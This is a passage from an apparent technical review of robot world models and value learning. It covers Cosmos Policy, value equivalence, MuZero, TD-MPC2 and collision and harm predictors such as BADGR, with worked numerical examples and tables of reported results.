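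The world model also improved imitation, raising the iron pickaxe rate from 0.6% to 16.9%. That agent had learned to predict both rewards and video before the test, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

The experiment included no pain signal. Minecraft has monsters and lava, but all 20 tasks reward the agent for mining, crafting, placing, opening or using something, and none penalises damage.

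A person playing inside the imagined game completed 14 of 16 tasks, compared with 5 in the best earlier model. The imagined game still has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes change for no reason. Such errors could mislead an agent whose rewards depend on what it has collected.

### Action, images and value as frames of one video

*Cosmos Policy* (2026) describes a design that adds no new outputs to the model, whereas Dreamer 4 has separate outputs for reward and value. The team started from Cosmos-Predict2, an NVIDIA model that generates a short video from an image and a text description, and trained it further on robot demonstrations. Everything the robot needs to know or predict becomes a frame of the video.

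For a robot with three cameras, the sequence has eleven frames. The first is blank. The next four hold the robot's current joint positions and three camera images, and the last six hold the action, the future joint positions, three future images and the value. The action frame holds a whole series of movements, which on the team's two-armed robot covers 50 time steps, or two seconds. The future frames show only the situation at the end of those two seconds.

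The program encodes joint positions, actions and values, which are not images, by filling a frame with copies of the numbers. For example, it converts a value of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 to 0.6 on a scale from −1 to 1, then writes 0.6 into every cell of the frame. The network generates frames by removing noise. To read the predicted value, the program averages the cells of the finished value frame and converts the average back to the original scale.

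The frames are in the order state, action, next state, value (s, a, s′, V(s′)). The same network can act as policy, world model or critic, depending on which frames it receives intact and which it generates from noise.

| Role | Frames it receives | Frames it generates | Share of each training batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | s | a, s′, V(s′) | 50% |
| World model | s, a | s′, V(s′) | 25% |
| Critic | s, a, s′ | V(s′) | 25% |

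The robot receives a single reward between 0 and 1 at the end of a task. The critic is trained to predict that reward, discounted for the steps remaining, instead of using temporal-difference learning. With γ = 0.99, the target is 0.61 at 50 steps before a complete success and 0 at every moment of a complete failure. The recordings are already finished, so the outcome is known during training. But the targets depend on the skill of whoever controlled the robot in the recordings, at first a human demonstrator.

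A reward for finishing the task also leaves out damage that does not affect the result. The team trained one version from random weights, without the knowledge from video, and it scored 80.8 out of 100 at folding shirts, based on the folding stages it completed. But its movements were so jerky that they might have damaged the robot over time, so the team stopped testing it.

### What the extra predictions contribute

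When Cosmos Policy controls a robot directly, the robot needs only the action, so the program can discard the predicted images and value. Learning to predict them still improves the actions. On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for one robot arm, the full system succeeded 98.5% of the time. Removing the extra prediction targets from the training of the policy and the world model lowered the success rate to 97.0%, doubling the failure rate from 1.5% to 3%.

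The effect was much larger on RoboCasa, a set of 24 simulated kitchen tasks, where the team removed one component after another:

| Version | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Full system | 67.1% |
| Without critic training | 66.6% |
| Also without world-model training | 64.0% |
| Policy no longer predicts value | 62.5% |
| Policy no longer predicts the next state | 44.4% |

Removing next-state prediction accounts for 18.1 points of the total drop. Removing value prediction from policy training accounts for 1.5 points, and with 3,600 trials per version, chance alone would often produce a gap that small. The team removed the components in only one order, and the split might differ in another order. Still, most of the training benefit seems to come from predicting future images and joint positions, while value is more useful for choosing between actions.

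### Why successful demonstrations were not enough

A planner has to predict which actions will fail in order to choose between them. Every state in a successful demonstration leads to success, so a critic trained only on such demonstrations learns how far away success is, but not what a failing state looks like. The world model has the same gap. In one of the team's tasks, where the robot has to pull open the slider of a plastic bag, the original model sometimes predicted that the robot would keep hold of the slider when it actually lost its grip.

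Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Quality*, tested how useful the original value predictions are for choosing between actions in RoboCasa. At each of 48 decision points, they sampled 16 candidate actions from Cosmos Policy and continued the simulation from each one to see whether the robot would succeed. Picking the candidate with the highest predicted value succeeded 66.7% of the time, compared with 68.9% for a random choice and 79.2% for a perfect choice.

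The choice mattered at only 6 of the 48 decision points, because at the others all the candidates succeeded or all failed. At those six, choosing the candidate with the highest predicted value never succeeded, while choosing at random would have succeeded about once. Six cases are too few to show that the predictions are worse than chance. In a second test, with 64 decision points and longer actions, choosing by predicted value succeeded 51.6% of the time. Random choice would have succeeded 50.2% of the time, and perfect choice 59.4%.

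The RoboCasa training data contained some failures, because roughly 10 to 20 percent of the demonstrations in RoboCasa and LIBERO fail when the simulator replays them. These were evidently too few to teach the critic to tell good candidates from bad ones. Yuan and colleagues separately found that the critic's predictions for candidates at the same decision point typically differed by only 0.002.

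The Cosmos Policy team therefore collected 648 recordings of robots attempting the tasks, including failures, and used them to refine a copy of the network. They devoted 90% of the copy's training to the world model and critic roles. It then predicted the loss of grip on the slider more accurately.

Only 244 of these 648 recordings came from Cosmos Policy. The team had tested five policies, including Cosmos Policy, in 101 trials each, and added 143 recordings of Cosmos Policy with the plastic bag. The refined values therefore partly describe how well the four other policies, most of them less skilled, would have finished the task.

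### Planning with fifteen predictions per candidate

With the refined copy, the robot can plan in four steps:

1. The original network proposes eight candidate actions, each two seconds long.
2. The refined copy predicts three possible next states for each candidate.
3. It predicts the value of each next state five times, which makes fifteen predictions per candidate.
4. The program combines the fifteen into one score, and the robot carries out the whole of the best-scoring action.

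The fifteen predictions can disagree, so the program checks whether most of them indicate success or failure and then averages only that majority. If nine predictions are 0.8 and six are 0.1, the score is 0.8, although the plain average is 0.52. This candidate would score higher than one whose fifteen predictions are all 0.75.

The rule makes sense if the six low predictions are mistakes by the network. If they reflect a real 40% chance of failure, the rule ignores that risk. At the blind corner, where one trip in five ends in a collision, it would usually assign the short route a value of 6 instead of 0.4 and send the robot that way.

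The team tested planning from difficult starting positions on its two hardest tasks, collecting scattered candies in a bowl and putting a candy into a plastic bag. Planning raised the average score by 12.5 points out of 100. Each task has five stages worth 20 points each, so the gain is a little more than half a stage and doesn't necessarily mean 12.5% more completed tasks.

The team also compared two ways of predicting value. One valued only the predicted next state, V(s′), while the other valued the current state and action directly, Q(s, a), without predicting the next state. Valuing the predicted state gave the higher score. The direct version has to learn from final outcomes both what an action does and how good the result is, and 648 recordings offer few final outcomes. The other version also learns what an action does from the images. The team suspects that the direct version also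 overfits, memorising its few examples. Brody's separate model of the cart and pole gave a similar advantage.

Each planning search took 4.9 seconds on eight high-end processors, compared with 0.95 seconds on one processor without planning. An attempt at either task allows 44 seconds of movement and 22 searches, so the robot could spend about 108 seconds waiting. The delay doesn't matter with candies on a table, but it would if an object were falling or a person were walking past.

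### Successors from 2026

*From World Models to World Action Models* (Zhang, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) uses the term world action model for a policy that links its choice of action to a prediction of what the robot will observe. Several such systems have followed Cosmos Policy, but not all predict value.

Azuma, Miyanishi and colleagues (2026), in *NavWAM*, applied the design to a mobile robot that has to reach the place shown in a photograph. Their sequence has nine frames, and they divide training among the three roles in the same 50/25/25 proportions. The value measures progress towards the goal:

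value = 1 − (distance to the goal ÷ maximum distance),

with results below 0 counted as 0. If the maximum is 10 metres, a robot 3 metres from the goal has a value of 0.7. For recordings of real robots, the distance is a straight line, so a wall in the way does not lower the value, and neither does a collision.

Predicting images alone worked poorly, giving an average position error of 0.326 over four steps with a search over 120 candidate actions. The error fell to 0.107 when the network also learned to predict actions and the robot's position, and adding value prediction reduced it further. On a real robot, NavWAM reached the goal in 19 of 24 runs, compared with 14 for OmniVLA, a larger model that outputs actions without predicting images, and 4 for a planner that searched through predicted views. NavWAM clearly did better than the planner, but its lead over OmniVLA could be due to chance.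 In all these tests, the robot directly carried out the action NavWAM generated, so value helped only as a training target.

Other successors leave value out. *Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos* (2026) follows the Cosmos Policy recipe with a newer video model, but trains it only on images and actions. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) presents a single model for video, audio, text and actions, but does not list value among them.

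Some systems also skip the imagined images when the robot acts. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026) describes Fast-WAM, which learns to predict video during training but generates none during a task. Removing video prediction from training hurt its performance more than skipping video generation at run time. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) describes WLA-0, whose video predictor can be switched off during a task or used to select among candidate actions.

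*Valdi* (2026) keeps both reward and value predictions, trains them together with a diffusion model of the latent state, and plans with the combined model. In a simulated car race, using one denoising step matched a simpler deterministic model, which always predicts the same future from the same state and actions. Using more steps produced more varied predictions but worse driving.

### The case for one model

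Hou and colleagues see a general trend in robotics towards closer links between prediction and action, and they count single-network designs like Cosmos Policy as part of it. The amount of information in video is a strong argument for such designs. A 60-minute game of Minecraft at 20 frames per second has 72,000 frames, each with about 690,000 colour values at the resolution Dreamer 4 uses. The reward for a task may be nonzero only once in that hour. A network that learns from reward alone would get almost no guidance from the rest of the game, but predicting video lets it learn from every frame.

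What the network learns from video can then help it predict reward and value. A model that can predict a cup sliding off a table has little more to learn to predict the penalty for breaking it. Unlabeled video is also plentiful. When Hafner and colleagues gave their model the players' actions for only 100 of the 2,541 hours, one measure of image accuracy still improved by 85% as much as it did with all the actions. Earlier training on video also helped Cosmos Policy, which succeeded 98.5% of the time on LIBERO, compared with 94.6% for a version that started from random weights.

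A single network is also simpler to build, and it lets an engineer see the predicted future that a value is based on. If the value is low, for example, the images may show the robot dropping the bag.

But the different predictions share one network, and an image has far more numbers to predict than a value does. Azuma and colleagues had to give errors in the action frame five times the usual weight to keep image errors from dominating training.

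*ViVa* (Lv, Li and colleagues, 2026) turns a video model into a critic for robot tasks such as folding shirts and packing boxes. Lower values are better. The value starts near 1 and falls to 0 over a successful attempt, while a failed attempt has an extra penalty of 1 throughout, so halfway through, a success has a value of 0.5 and a failure 1.5. The network predicts this value together with the robot's future joint positions. Predicting future camera images as well made the values less accurate, so the team left those images out.

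## Models trained to predict value and little else

Some researchers go further than Lv and colleagues and leave sensory predictions out of the whole world model. They argue that a model used only to choose actions has to predict rewards and values accurately, but nothing else.

Researchers train models this way mainly because a network has limited capacity and most of an image is irrelevant to choosing an action. *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (Hansen, Wang and Su, 2022) gives shading as an example of a detail a model can leave out. Learning to predict shading uses data and capacity that could go toward predicting the reward.

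### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a definition. It uses the same one-step update as temporal-difference learning. Take a policy π and any function v that assigns a number to each state. The update gives each state s a new number:

T_π v(s) = E[r + γv(s′)]

Here E is the average over the actions that π might choose and the states s′ that might follow. A learned model has its own version of the update, T̃_π v, which uses the model's predicted rewards and next states. The model is value-equivalent to the real world, for a set of policies Π and a set of functions 𝒱, if

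T_π v = T̃_π v for every π in Π and every v in 𝒱.

The model may differ from the world in any way that leaves these updates unchanged. Suppose the robot from the two-route example takes one step along the long route. It is now seven steps from the goal, a position worth 10 − 7 = 3, so with γ = 1 the correct update for the starting point is −1 + 3 = 2. A model that predicts red walls instead of white ones gives the same update. So does a model that puts the robot in the wrong corridor, if its position there is also seven steps from the goal.

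At the blind corner, the model can even replace the two possible outcomes with one that never happens. The real reward there averages −5. The robot reaches a position worth 8 four times in five, and otherwise the run ends, so the next position is worth 6.4 on average. A model that always predicts a reward of −5 and an imaginary position worth 6.4 gives the correct update, 1.4. A planner using all these false predictions would still value the long route at 2 and the short one at 0.4, and correctly choose the long route.

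The equivalence can fail when the task changes. Suppose the robot now has to collect a parcel, again for a reward of 10. The parcel is two steps from the robot's real position but nine steps from the wrong corridor. The correct update is −1 + 8 = 7, but the model gives −1 + 1 = 0.

Grimm and colleagues proved that adding policies or functions to the two sets never enlarges the set of equivalent models and usually shrinks it. If the model must be right for all policies and all functions, only a perfect model qualifies. For example, a full description of the transitions in a world with 10 positions and 4 actions has 360 free numbers. If the model's updates are correct for four sufficiently different policies and five sufficiently different functions, at most 200 of those numbers remain free. With ten such functions, none remain free.

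They also proved that a model with the right rewards that is correct for two value functions is correct for every weighted sum of them. This is useful for pain signals. If a model gives correct updates for the value of reaching the goal and for the expected penalty from collisions, designers can double the weight of collisions without making the model wrong about the current policy. The best policy may change under the new weights, however, and the model might be wrong about the new policy.

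Grimm and colleagues trained two kinds of model on the same data, collected by acting at random. One learned to predict the next state as accurately as possible, and the other learned to match the value updates. The second kind led to better policies in a maze of four rooms, a ball-catching game and pole balancing. In the maze and the ball game, its advantage was greatest when the models had little capacity. These are small problems, and the team chose in advance which functions to match, whereas a robot normally has to learn its values and its model at the same time.

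### The Value Prediction Network

*Value Prediction Network* (Oh, Singh and Lee, 2017) describes a system that learns to model its environment and predict value together. An encoder turns the observation into a latent state, and three other parts predict the next latent state, the reward and the value. An action, such as driving to the next junction, can last several steps, so the network also predicts how much to discount later rewards.

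To choose an action, the network predicts the result of each candidate, continues from the four most promising ones, and repeats this to a depth of three. Beyond that depth, it follows only the best candidate. A plan five actions deep yields five estimates of the same return, because the critic can estimate the rest of the return after one action, after two, and so on. The network averages the five estimates.

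Training compares predictions made up to k actions ahead with what happened:

loss = Σ [(R − v)² + (r − r̂)² + (error in predicted duration)²]

Here r and r̂ are the actual and predicted rewards, v is the predicted value, and R is a target that combines real rewards with a value from planning for the rewards after them. No term applies directly to the latent state, so two rooms that look completely different can have the same latent state if they lead to the same rewards and values.

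Oh and colleagues tested the network in a small maze where an agent had 20 steps to collect as many objects as possible. They compared it with a network that planned by predicting the next observation, and with DQN, which learns values without planning. In the random version of the maze, objects moved and the agent's actions sometimes repeated.

| Method | Average reward, predictable maze | Average reward, random maze |
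|---|---|---|
| Always take the nearest object | 8.61 | 7.58 |
| DQN | 8.66 | 7.85 |
| Planning with predicted observations | 9.30 | 7.55 |
| Value Prediction Network | 9.29 | 8.11 |

The two planners did equally well when the maze was predictable. In the random maze, the observation predictor tended to output an average of the possible next images, with each object appearing faintly in several places. The value of this blurred image is not the average of the possible images' values. The Value Prediction Network avoided the problem because it was trained to predict value.

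This result counts against observation predictors that output a single image, but the experiment did not include a generative model like Dreamer 4.

The network can also learn about harm without a separate pain signal. In Enduro, an Atari driving game, it gave lower values to action sequences that ended in a collision with another car. In Seaquest, a submarine game, it gave the lowest value to a path on which an enemy killed the player.

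### MuZero's tree search

MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) at DeepMind describe in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, applied the same idea on a much larger scale. Its predecessor, AlphaZero, needed a perfect simulator of each board game for its search. MuZero searches with a learned model that has three parts:

- the representation function h turns recent observations into a latent state,
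- the dynamics function g takes a latent state and an action and predicts the reward and the next latent state,
- the prediction function f takes a latent state and predicts a value and a policy, meaning a probability for each action.

MuZero looks ahead by building a tree in which each node is a latent state and each branch an action. It repeats three steps, 50 times per decision in Atari games and 800 times in board games:

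1. Starting from the current state, it follows the branch with the highest score at each node until it reaches an action it has not yet tried.
2. It uses g to predict the reward and next latent state for that action, and f to predict the value and policy there.
3. It passes the result back up the path, adding the predicted rewards along the way, and updates the average value of every branch it followed.

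The score of an action a in step 1 is

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N ÷ (1 + N(a)),

where Q(a) is its average value so far, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, P(a) is the probability from the policy network, N(a) is the number of times the search has tried a, and N is the total for all actions at that node. The factor c is about 1.25 in searches of this size. The second term favours actions that the policy network rates highly and those that the search has rarely tried.

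After the search, MuZero picks an action at random, with more visited actions more likely to be picked. The visit counts are also the training targets for the policy network. If the network gives the long route a probability of 0.4 but 45 of the search's 50 visits go to it, training moves the prediction towards 0.9.

The loss adds up three errors at the current state and at each of the five steps ahead:

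loss = Σ [reward error + value error + policy error] + c′‖θ‖²

The last term, in which c′ is a small constant, only keeps the network's weights θ from growing too large. The reward target is the reward received. The value target is the result of the game or, in Atari, several real rewards plus a value from a later search. The latent state does not have to resemble the board or screen, or contain enough information to reconstruct them, and MuZero can learn its own internal rules as long as they lead to the right predictions.

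MuZero even has to learn that games end. Its search can continue past a final position, so the model learns during training that nothing changes after that point. A robot using this design would likewise have to learn that no reward follows a crash.

In Go, MuZero was slightly stronger than AlphaZero. Even with 10 seconds per move, about a hundred times longer than in training, the trained MuZero played as well as a search with a perfect simulator. In Atari, it beat the best earlier agent in 42 of 57 games. Searching beyond about 100 simulations brought no gain there, and the policy network played well with almost no search. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the model was less accurate in Atari than in Go.

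### How TD-MPC2 adds a check on the latent state

Tree search suits games with a short list of moves, but a robot's motor commands can take any value within a range. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes Sampled MuZero, a variant that extends tree search to such actions. TD-MPC2 (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) instead samples short sequences of movements and improves them.

Its model has an encoder h, a dynamics network, a reward head, a critic Q that values a latent state and an action together, and a policy network. The first four learn from a loss with three terms, summed over a few steps:

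loss = Σₜ 0.5ᵗ [20‖ẑₜ₊₁ − h(oₜ₊₁)‖² + 0.1 × reward error + 0.1 × value error]

Here ẑₜ₊₁ is the predicted latent state and h(oₜ₊₁) is the one the encoder computes from the real next observation. The first term, the latent-consistency loss, penalises any difference between them. The errors are on different scales, so the factors 20 and 0.1 do not make this term 200 times as important as the others.

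The consistency loss gives the dynamics network a training signal at every step, including the many with zero reward. But it applies only to what the encoder keeps. If the encoder ignores wall colour, two views that differ only in that colour have the same latent state, and the model never has to predict it. Alone, this loss would also allow a useless solution in which every observation has the same latent state. The reward and value losses discourage this, and training treats h(oₜ₊₁) as a fixed target so that the encoder cannot move it closer to the prediction.

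At each moment the robot plans as follows:

1. The program samples 512 sequences of three actions. The policy network supplies 24 of them, and the rest are random variations on the previous plan.
2. It runs each sequence through the model and scores it by the three predicted rewards plus the critic's value for the rest, all discounted as usual.
3. It takes the 64 best sequences, averages them with more weight on the higher scores, and samples new sequences around the result.
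4. After six rounds, or eight for robots with many joints, the robot carries out the first action and plans again.

Most of the score usually comes from the critic. If every step brings a reward of 1 and γ is 0.99, the return is 100, and the three predicted rewards supply only 2.97 of it. The critic also predicts returns for the policy network instead of the stronger planner. According to Wang, Guo and colleagues (2025) in *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control*, this makes its values inaccurate on hard tasks.

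Hansen and colleagues tested TD-MPC2 on 104 simulated control tasks, using the same settings for all of them. It did better overall than its predecessor TD-MPC, Dreamer 3, and a leading method that learns without a model. On the hardest manipulation task, picking up any of 74 objects, it succeeded more than 60% of the time, while the other methods failed to learn.

In nearly all these tests, the agent received joint angles, positions and similar readings instead of camera images, so it had little irrelevant detail to ignore. On ten tasks with camera images, TD-MPC2 performed about as well as Dreamer 3, which does predict images. The tasks also had fixed lengths, and TD-MPC2, unlike Dreamer 3, does not predict whether an episode will continue.

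### What goes wrong with unfamiliar behaviour

The main objection to these models is that values depend on the policy and the task. A model that learns only what affected the value of past behaviour may misjudge new behaviour, which a planner must evaluate to improve on the old.

In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues trained 30 MuZero agents to balance a pole, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the total reward each agent's model predicted for a series of actions with the total those actions earned.

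The models' predictions for an agent's own behaviour were nearly perfect one or two steps ahead, but the errors grew steadily up to the limit of 10 steps, or 5 in Breakout. The models were therefore not fully value-equivalent even for the policy that had produced their data. A simplified version of MuZero's loss puts an upper bound on how far a model can be from value equivalence, which gave some reason to hope for better, but the bound guarantees little unless training makes the loss very small.

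He and colleagues next checked every possible sequence of 4 actions, or 8 in pole balancing. The model's error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. They also used models saved early in training to evaluate the same agent's later, better policies. In pole balancing and spacecraft landing, the early models made large errors, so a planner using one of them might not rate the better policy higher. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps are too few for the policies' rewards to differ much.

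This pattern is a concern for pain signals. A trained robot seldom steers towards a wall, so its model is likely to make some of its worst predictions about sequences that end in a collision.

In a final experiment, the team tested whether the models could support a search without help from the policy network. They gave every action the same prior probability and replaced the critic with random play inside the model. The search partly worked in pole balancing and failed completely in the other two tasks. Searches that used the true rules did much better under the same conditions, so the poor results came from the learned models.

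The test was harder than normal use, because MuZero usually has its critic. With the critic, planning clearly beat the policy network alone throughout training. He and colleagues suspect that much of MuZero's success comes from how learning a model improves its value and policy networks, and less from using the model to find better behaviour.

### Staying near the policy and restoring some detail

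Defenders of this approach can reply that MuZero rarely relies on its worst predictions, because its search seldom tries actions to which the policy network gives a low probability. Suppose the search has tried a state's other actions 49 times in total and has not yet tried an action with a probability of 0.01. By the formula above, that action scores 1.25 × 0.01 × 7, or about 0.09, so the search first tries any action with an average value above 0.09. With a probability of 0.25, the action would score 2.19, and the search would try it at once. He et al. confirmed in pole balancing that searches guided by the policy network had smaller prediction errors than unguided ones.

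This protection may also keep the agent from trying a good action to which the policy network assigns a low probability. The protection is weaker in TD-MPC2, where the policy network supplies fewer than 5% of the first candidates. A designer can also collect more varied data. Oh and colleagues trained their reward predictor partly on a million steps of random behaviour, which slightly improved the results. As with Brody's model, collecting such data is easier in a simulation than on a real robot.

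Another reply is that a consistency loss restores part of what the value-only approach leaves out. EfficientZero, a later version of MuZero, adds one much like TD-MPC2's. *Simplified Temporal Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested such a loss without a value function or a policy. The resulting latent model was accurate enough for a planner to make a simulated dog walk, a difficult task with 38 controls. He et al. expect richer losses of this kind to help with unfamiliar behaviour when data are scarce, but they did not test any. In *VPFlow*, Hu and Xu (2026) found that adding state prediction lowered their planner's success rate.

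A larger model can partly solve the problem of changing tasks. Hansen and colleagues trained a single TD-MPC2 model on 80 tasks, with an extra input that identifies the task. Its average score rose from 16 to 71 out of 100 as they enlarged it from 1 million to 317 million parameters. After the same short period of practice on ten new tasks, a smaller model already trained on 70 others did about twice as well as a model starting from scratch.

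A model with a consistency loss can still lack the information that a new penalty requires. If puddles have never affected a robot's rewards or movements, its encoder can omit them, and the consistency loss will not penalize the omission because it compares only encoded states. A designer who later adds a penalty for driving through water would have to retrain the encoder as well as the reward head. A model that predicts camera images is more likely to represent the puddles already.

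## Separate predictors for collisions and damage

Some researchers have robots predict harmful events such as collisions separately from reward, and combine the two only when the robot chooses an action. If a robot already predicts whether each path it considers goes through water, the designer can then add a penalty for puddles just by deciding how much water should count. Keeping the predictions separate also lets designers set a limit on harm that applies however large the reward is. The approach grew out of work on robots that learned from their own crashes.

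### Learning from slow crashes

A robot that learns about collisions by colliding may wreck itself before it has learned enough. In *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017) had robots move slowly wherever their predictions were unreliable, so that most early crashes would be gentle. They tested the method on a small four-rotor drone and a model car.

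A neural network receives a small greyscale image and a planned sequence of actions, and predicts the probability that the robot will hit something during that sequence. Its training needs no human labels, because the robot records whether a collision followed. The planner then picks the sequence with the lowest cost:

cost = task cost + P̃ × λ_coll × speed²

The task cost grows as the robot departs from a target speed, and λ_coll is a weight that the designers choose. Because the speed is squared, a collision at half the speed costs a quarter as much. P̃ is a cautious estimate of the collision probability,

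P̃ = L(m + λ_std × s), with L(y) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ʸ),

where m is the average output of several versions of the network, s is their standard deviation, and λ_std sets how much disagreement counts. Each version learns from a different random sample of the data, with some of its units randomly switched off. The versions tend to agree about scenes that resemble the training data and disagree about unfamiliar ones.

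Suppose the average output is −2, which corresponds to a collision probability of 0.12, and λ_std is 2. The cautious estimate is then 0.14 in a familiar corridor, where s might be 0.1, and 0.5 in an unfamiliar one, where s might be 1. If the task cost is the squared difference from a target of 1.6 metres per second and λ_coll is 4, the optimal speed is about 1.0 metres per second in the familiar corridor and 0.5 in the unfamiliar one.

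In simulation, a drone that ignored uncertainty came close to its target speed but had high-speed crashes during training. Adding the uncertainty term reduced crash speeds, but weighting it too heavily kept the drone from reaching its target speed. Kahn and colleagues replaced the term with a constant to check whether the drone was safer only because it flew more slowly everywhere. Small constants slowed the drone without making it safer, and a large one made it safer but much worse at its task. Raising λ_coll did not make training safer either, probably because a larger collision penalty has little effect where the network wrongly predicts no collision.

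The real quadrotor had to fly around one obstacle at 1.6 metres per second. Over five repetitions, the uncertainty term led to far fewer crashes, especially fast ones, but the drone ended up slower than without it. The car learned from about 15 minutes of driving. With the term, it had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second, at a similar average speed. With or without the term, nearly 70% of its final drives avoided a collision. The team ran each version of the car experiment only twice, so the 13% difference could be due to chance.

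### Four hours of driving in a corridor

The same group then let a model car drive itself around one floor of a university building for four hours. *Self-supervised Deep Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Computation Graphs for Robot Navigation* (Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues, 2017) describes the network, which the paper calls a generalized computation graph. It receives the current images and a sequence of actions, and makes one prediction for each action plus a final prediction about what comes afterwards. This is ordinary value learning when the network takes a single action and predicts a reward and a final value, but the network can also take a long sequence of actions and predict the probability of a collision at each step, which makes it a model of one kind of future event.

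One experiment compared value prediction with collision prediction in a simulated car that drove at a constant speed. The reward was 2 at every step without a collision and 0 otherwise, so rewards and collision labels held the same information. The network still learned faster and drove better when it predicted collisions. Training checks a separate collision prediction against the recording at each of 16 steps, but only one predicted total for the value version, so the collision version gets more direct evidence of when the crash happened. Without bootstrapping, which means using the network's own later predictions as training targets, the value version failed to learn, while the collision version did very well.

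On the real car, the team compared its method with double Q-learning, a standard way of learning values, using the same recordings.

| Distance before a crash | Random driving | Double Q-learning | Collision prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 3.4 m | 7.2 m | 52.4 m |
| Median | 2.8 m | 6.1 m | 29.3 m |
| Longest | 8.0 m | 21.5 m | 197.0 m |

Double Q-learning might have done better with data from its own driving. The task also suited collision prediction, because the car had no destination and only had to keep moving at a fixed speed. A person had to step in about every 30 minutes, when the car flipped over.

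### How BADGR labels its own experience

A robot with a destination has to weigh avoiding collisions against other aims. In *BADGR*, Kahn, Abbeel and Levine (2020) built a four-wheeled outdoor robot that predicts, for each step of a planned path, whether it will collide, how bumpy the ground will be, and where it will end up.

The robot drove semi-randomly for 42 hours. A program then labelled the recordings using the robot's sensor readings. In urban areas, it counted a collision when LIDAR, a laser distance sensor, measured an obstacle close by. Off-road, it counted one when the robot's motion dropped suddenly, as happens when a robot gets stuck. It labelled the ground as bumpy when the robot's rotation exceeded a threshold.

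To plan, the robot adds up a penalty for every predicted step:

penalty = collision + α_pos × heading error + α_bump × bumpiness

Each term lies between 0 and 1, and the user sets the two weights α. If the network predicts a collision, the other two terms also become 1, so no step without a collision can have a worse score.

In an urban test, the robot reached its goal in all 25 runs, with an average bumpiness of 8.7. When Kahn and colleagues left the bumpiness term out of the score, it still reached the goal every time, but average bumpiness rose to 15.0. The robot had learned from its motion sensor that paved paths are smoother than grass, but this affected its route only when the score included bumpiness.

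In tall grass, a comparison robot that navigated by LIDAR treated the grass as a solid obstacle and sometimes did not move. BADGR had driven through grass before, so it could predict which patches it could cross. This experience did not always transfer to new places. In one new area, BADGR crashed on every trial, but after three more hours of driving there, it reached the goal every time.

### Changing a penalty without retraining

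The two-route example shows what a designer gains from separate predictions. Suppose an engineer fits the robot with a soft bumper and lowers the collision penalty from 20 to 5. A robot that predicts collisions separately still predicts p = 0.2 at the blind corner. It can recompute the value of the short route as

6(1 − p) − 7p = 6 − 13p,

which is 3.4. The long route is worth 2, so the robot switches to the short one without retraining. A critic trained on the combined reward would still value the short route at 0.4. The robot would keep taking the long route, and lose 1.4 per run, until someone corrected the rewards in its recordings and retrained the critic.

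This works because the probability of a collision on a particular path doesn't depend on the penalty or on what the robot usually does. A prediction of all future collisions, like any value, still goes out of date when the policy changes.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) applies a related idea to long-run predictions. A successor representation predicts how often the agent will visit each state, so a program can multiply those frequencies by new costs. The experiments changed the costs after training, but each change also altered the best achievable success rate, so the scores are hard to compare.

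### From collisions to clearance

Recent navigation systems often predict a robot's clearance, which is how close it will come to an obstacle, instead of whether it will hit one. *MonoMPC* (Sharma, Jadhav and colleagues, 2025) argues that clearance is easier to label because a program can calculate it for any path from a LIDAR scan, while a collision label requires the robot to drive the path.

Sharma, Jadhav and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Based Imitation Learning For Monocular Vision-Based Navigation*, used this to label 51 paths in each of 278,518 scenes, about 14 million in all, although the robot had driven only one path per scene. They needed LIDAR only for training and evaluation, and the robot drives with a single camera.

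Their network predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the smallest clearance along a path. In simplified form, the risk is the probability that this clearance is below 0.35 metres. If the mean is 0.5 metres and the standard deviation is 0.05, the risk is about 0.1%. If the standard deviation is 0.15, the risk rises to about 16%, so an overly uncertain prediction can make a safe path look dangerous. Training therefore adds a penalty when the network rates a safe path as risky or an unsafe path as safe.

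The 2026 robot collided in about 3 of 90 runs, compared with about 39 of 90 for MonoMPC, and drove more than twice as fast. Part of the improvement probably comes from memory, since MonoMPC used only the latest image, while its successor uses images from the last two seconds, which helps with obstacles that have just left the camera's view. The newer robot also learned from human driving how much weight to give to risk, which may also have helped. Sharma and colleagues kept the collision model fixed while the robot learned these weights, because training could otherwise have lowered the predicted risk by changing the predictor instead of the path.

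Separate collision predictors are also common on drones. *Deep Learning-based Robust Autonomous Navigation of Aerial Robots in Dense Forests* (2025) describes a network that predicts a collision probability for each candidate path. The network repeats the prediction with slightly different estimates of the drone's state to allow for measurement errors. *DevGRU* (2026) uses a simpler classifier that estimates the likelihood of a collision from one depth image, without considering a planned action.

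The predictor in *SIGN* (2025) estimates the probability of a collision from a depth image and an action. Labels that recorded only whether the drone had crashed worked poorly, because the predicted probability did not rise smoothly as an obstacle came closer. *SIGN* therefore mixes them in equal parts with labels based on distance. *Omni-IGN* (2026) reuses this predictor to filter the drone's actions. If the predicted probability exceeds a threshold, the program adjusts the action in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the probability, until the prediction is below the threshold or the program reaches a maximum number of steps.

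Speed is one reason a small predictor suits a drone. *Skytopia* (2026) points out that most navigation world models run in full at every control step. Unlike a ground robot, a drone in flight cannot stand still while it waits for the result.

### Harm signals from robot skin

A camera or LIDAR can show that contact is near, but touch sensors measure how hard the contact is. In *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes*, Babayeva, Rustler and Hoffmann (2026) covered a robot arm with ten air-filled pads, each with a pressure sensor. They call their subject artificial nociception, the detection of potentially damaging contact.

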